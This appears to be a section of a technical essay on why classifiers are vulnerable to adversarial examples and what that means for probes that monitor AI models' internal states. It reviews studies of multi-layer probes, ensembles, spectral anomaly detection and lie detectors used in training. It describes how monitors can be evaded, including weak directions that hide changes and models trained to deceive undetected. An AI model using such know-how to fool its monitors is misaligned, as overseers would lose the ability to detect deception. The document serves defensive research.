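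In high dimensions, testing can also miss a classifier's faults. Gilmer and colleagues used a million points to train a simpler network whose boundary depended on 500 coefficients, one per direction. Most of the coefficients were wrong, but their effects cancelled on typical inputs, so the network again made no mistakes on 20 million test points.

### How far the theory applies

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, extended the result to data that are not spread evenly. Let V be the highest density of a class relative to an even spread, and suppose that the classifier assigns the class at most half of the sphere. The share of the class that the classifier gets wrong, or that lies within a distance ε of an error, is then at least

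1 − 0.63 V e^(−(n − 1)ε²/2).

In 4,096 dimensions, this share reaches 99% at a distance of 0.045 when V is 1, and at 0.073 when V is 1,000. But when the data lie close to a low-dimensional subspace, V can be so large that the guarantee disappears.

Shafahi and colleagues conclude that the distribution of the data matters more than dimension. For example, replacing each pixel of an image with a 2 × 2 block of identical pixels quadruples the dimension and doubles the image's length as a vector. The change needed to fool the best possible classifier also doubles, so the classifier is no more fragile than before.

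*Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (Pal, Sulam and Vidal, 2023) proves that a robust classifier can exist only if the data concentrate in a very small part of the space, and that one does exist if the classes are also far enough apart. This is encouraging for monitors if harmless and harmful states occupy separate, compact regions, but the general proof does not show how to find the classifier.

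Uneven variance also weakens the sphere result. For images of handwritten digits, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a set of errors with a 1% error rate and an average distance of 6.59. A real network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors at a distance of only 1.3, so it was much more fragile than the geometry required. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) concludes that the sphere result probably does not by itself explain practical adversarial examples. Variance in the residual stream is often very uneven too, so 0.036 is not a prediction for real monitors.

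More recently, *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) linked a classifier's fragility to the range of inputs it confidently assigns to a class. The researchers started from random noise and adjusted it until a classifier confidently assigned it to a chosen class. For a standard classifier of small photographs, the resulting images had a participation ratio of about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, while real photographs of one class had a ratio of about 10. Across 18 networks, those whose accepted inputs occupied fewer dimensions were more robust.

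This evidence is only correlational. The participation ratio also does not measure the size of a region, since shrinking the region evenly leaves the ratio unchanged. *Adversarial Vulnerability as a Consequence of On-Manifold Inseparibility* (2024) offers the related explanation that classifiers would naturally resist small changes if the data had no redundant dimensions.

The comparable region for a monitor is the set of states it classifies as harmless. A linear probe accepts every state on one side of a threshold, however extreme, so this region extends along every dimension of the space. Reading fewer directions does not shrink the region, and it helps only if the unread directions have no influence.

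### Many layers and varied probes

People have evaded monitors of models' internal states in experiments. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports that its improved probes do not significantly reduce the success of attacks that adapt to the defence.

One defence is to monitor many layers. If monitors on six layers each missed 10% of cases independently, all six would miss only one case in a million. But every layer adds to the same residual stream, so the monitors' errors are probably correlated and the real benefit is smaller.

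In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested this defence on Claude Sonnet 4. They trained a linear probe to detect harmful answers about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and applied it to about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attempts to obtain such answers. About 1.4% of attacks succeeded when the probe read every layer, and reading fewer layers consistently gave worse results. However, the attackers were not adapting to this probe. The probe also flagged more harmless scientific requests than separate classifier models did.

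Reading several layers also helps probes detect deception. *Linear Probe Accuracy Scales with Model Size and Benefits from Multi-Layer Ensembling* reports that combining layers restored good performance on some kinds of deception that single-layer probes missed entirely. The FIBS probes read six layers.

A second defence is to combine monitors that make different mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe and a separate classifier agreed less than two such classifiers did. Averaging the probe with a classifier gave the best protection, although they chose the weights using the test data.

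They then used such a combination to guard Claude Sonnet 4.5, and testers found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts. The rate for an older system without probes was almost four times as high. The improvement is likely but not certain, because even at the older system's rate, testers would find at most one weakness in that many attempts about one time in nine.

*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) found no significant linear subspace for deception, but probes with five or more dimensions recovered the signal from many weak features. Many weak directions can therefore help a monitor as well as hide a change from it. Training on a wider range of writing styles restored near-perfect detection in models with 4 and 27 billion parameters. But detecting deception after a change of style is easier than detecting it when an opponent is trying to avoid detection.

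Kramár and colleagues similarly found that probes were unreliable on unfamiliar inputs, as those trained on short prompts often failed on long ones. They reduced errors by sending a language model the 8% of cases in which the probe was least certain.

### Spectral anomaly detection

A monitor can look for unusual changes in the overall pattern of activity instead of reading chosen directions. *EigenTrack* (Ettori, Darabi and colleagues, 2025) collects the states of the most recent tokens from several layers and computes the eigenvalues of their covariance. It summarises these in 22 numbers, including the largest eigenvalues, the gaps between them and their distance from the Marchenko–Pastur law for noise. A small recurrent network tracks how these numbers change as the model generates text.

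Pooling tokens can reveal changes that are too spread out to see in a single state. Suppose the push of length 95, spread over 990 weak directions, affects 50 tokens in the same way. Noise alone would produce eigenvalues up to about 2,970, while the push would produce one of about 11,100. This calculation assumes the tokens vary independently. Real activations already have large outlier eigenvalues, which could hide the new one.

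Ettori and colleagues report AUROCs of 0.82–0.94 for detecting hallucinations and 0.85–0.96 for detecting unfamiliar inputs, in models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. To produce hallucinations, they asked questions unrelated to the passage the model was given, so the detector may have learned to recognise mismatched questions. The unfamiliar inputs were legal questions, and a simple distance measure detected these almost as well as their detector did for the 7-billion-parameter LLaMa model (AUROC 0.920 compared with 0.924).

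They did not test deception or deliberate evasion. They also trained the detector on labelled examples of each problem, so the results do not show that it would detect a new one. They hypothesize that a model's states become more like noise when it hallucinates, but a model that is lying on purpose might not show this change.

Adversarial examples can look ordinary. In the sphere experiments, the errors lay on the same spheres as the ordinary data, so a monitor could not identify them by position alone. Shafahi and colleagues note that by 2018 researchers had already broken an image-attack detector based on local intrinsic dimension.

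### Keeping monitor scores out of training

If training rewards a low monitor score, a model can lower its score either by behaving better or by changing its states along directions that the monitor reads but that don't affect the output. A small influential subspace leaves more directions available for the second kind of change, which would make the monitor less accurate without making the model safer.

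*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* examines the effects of using lie detectors in training. With a detector set to catch 99% of deceptive responses, the rate of undetected deception was 34% in a Llama model with 1 billion parameters and 14% in one with 405 billion. If the detector had still caught 99% after training, the rate could not have exceeded 1%. Training therefore seems to have favoured deception that the detector missed, though less so in the larger model.

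Developers may find it hard to keep a monitor's scores out of training. Hollinsworth and colleagues point to many incidents in which developers of leading models accidentally put training pressure on the models' written reasoning. Developers could make a similar mistake with a monitor of internal states if they repeatedly used its scores to choose between versions of a model. They could use one monitor for training and reserve another for testing, but if the two read similar directions, training against the first could also weaken the second.
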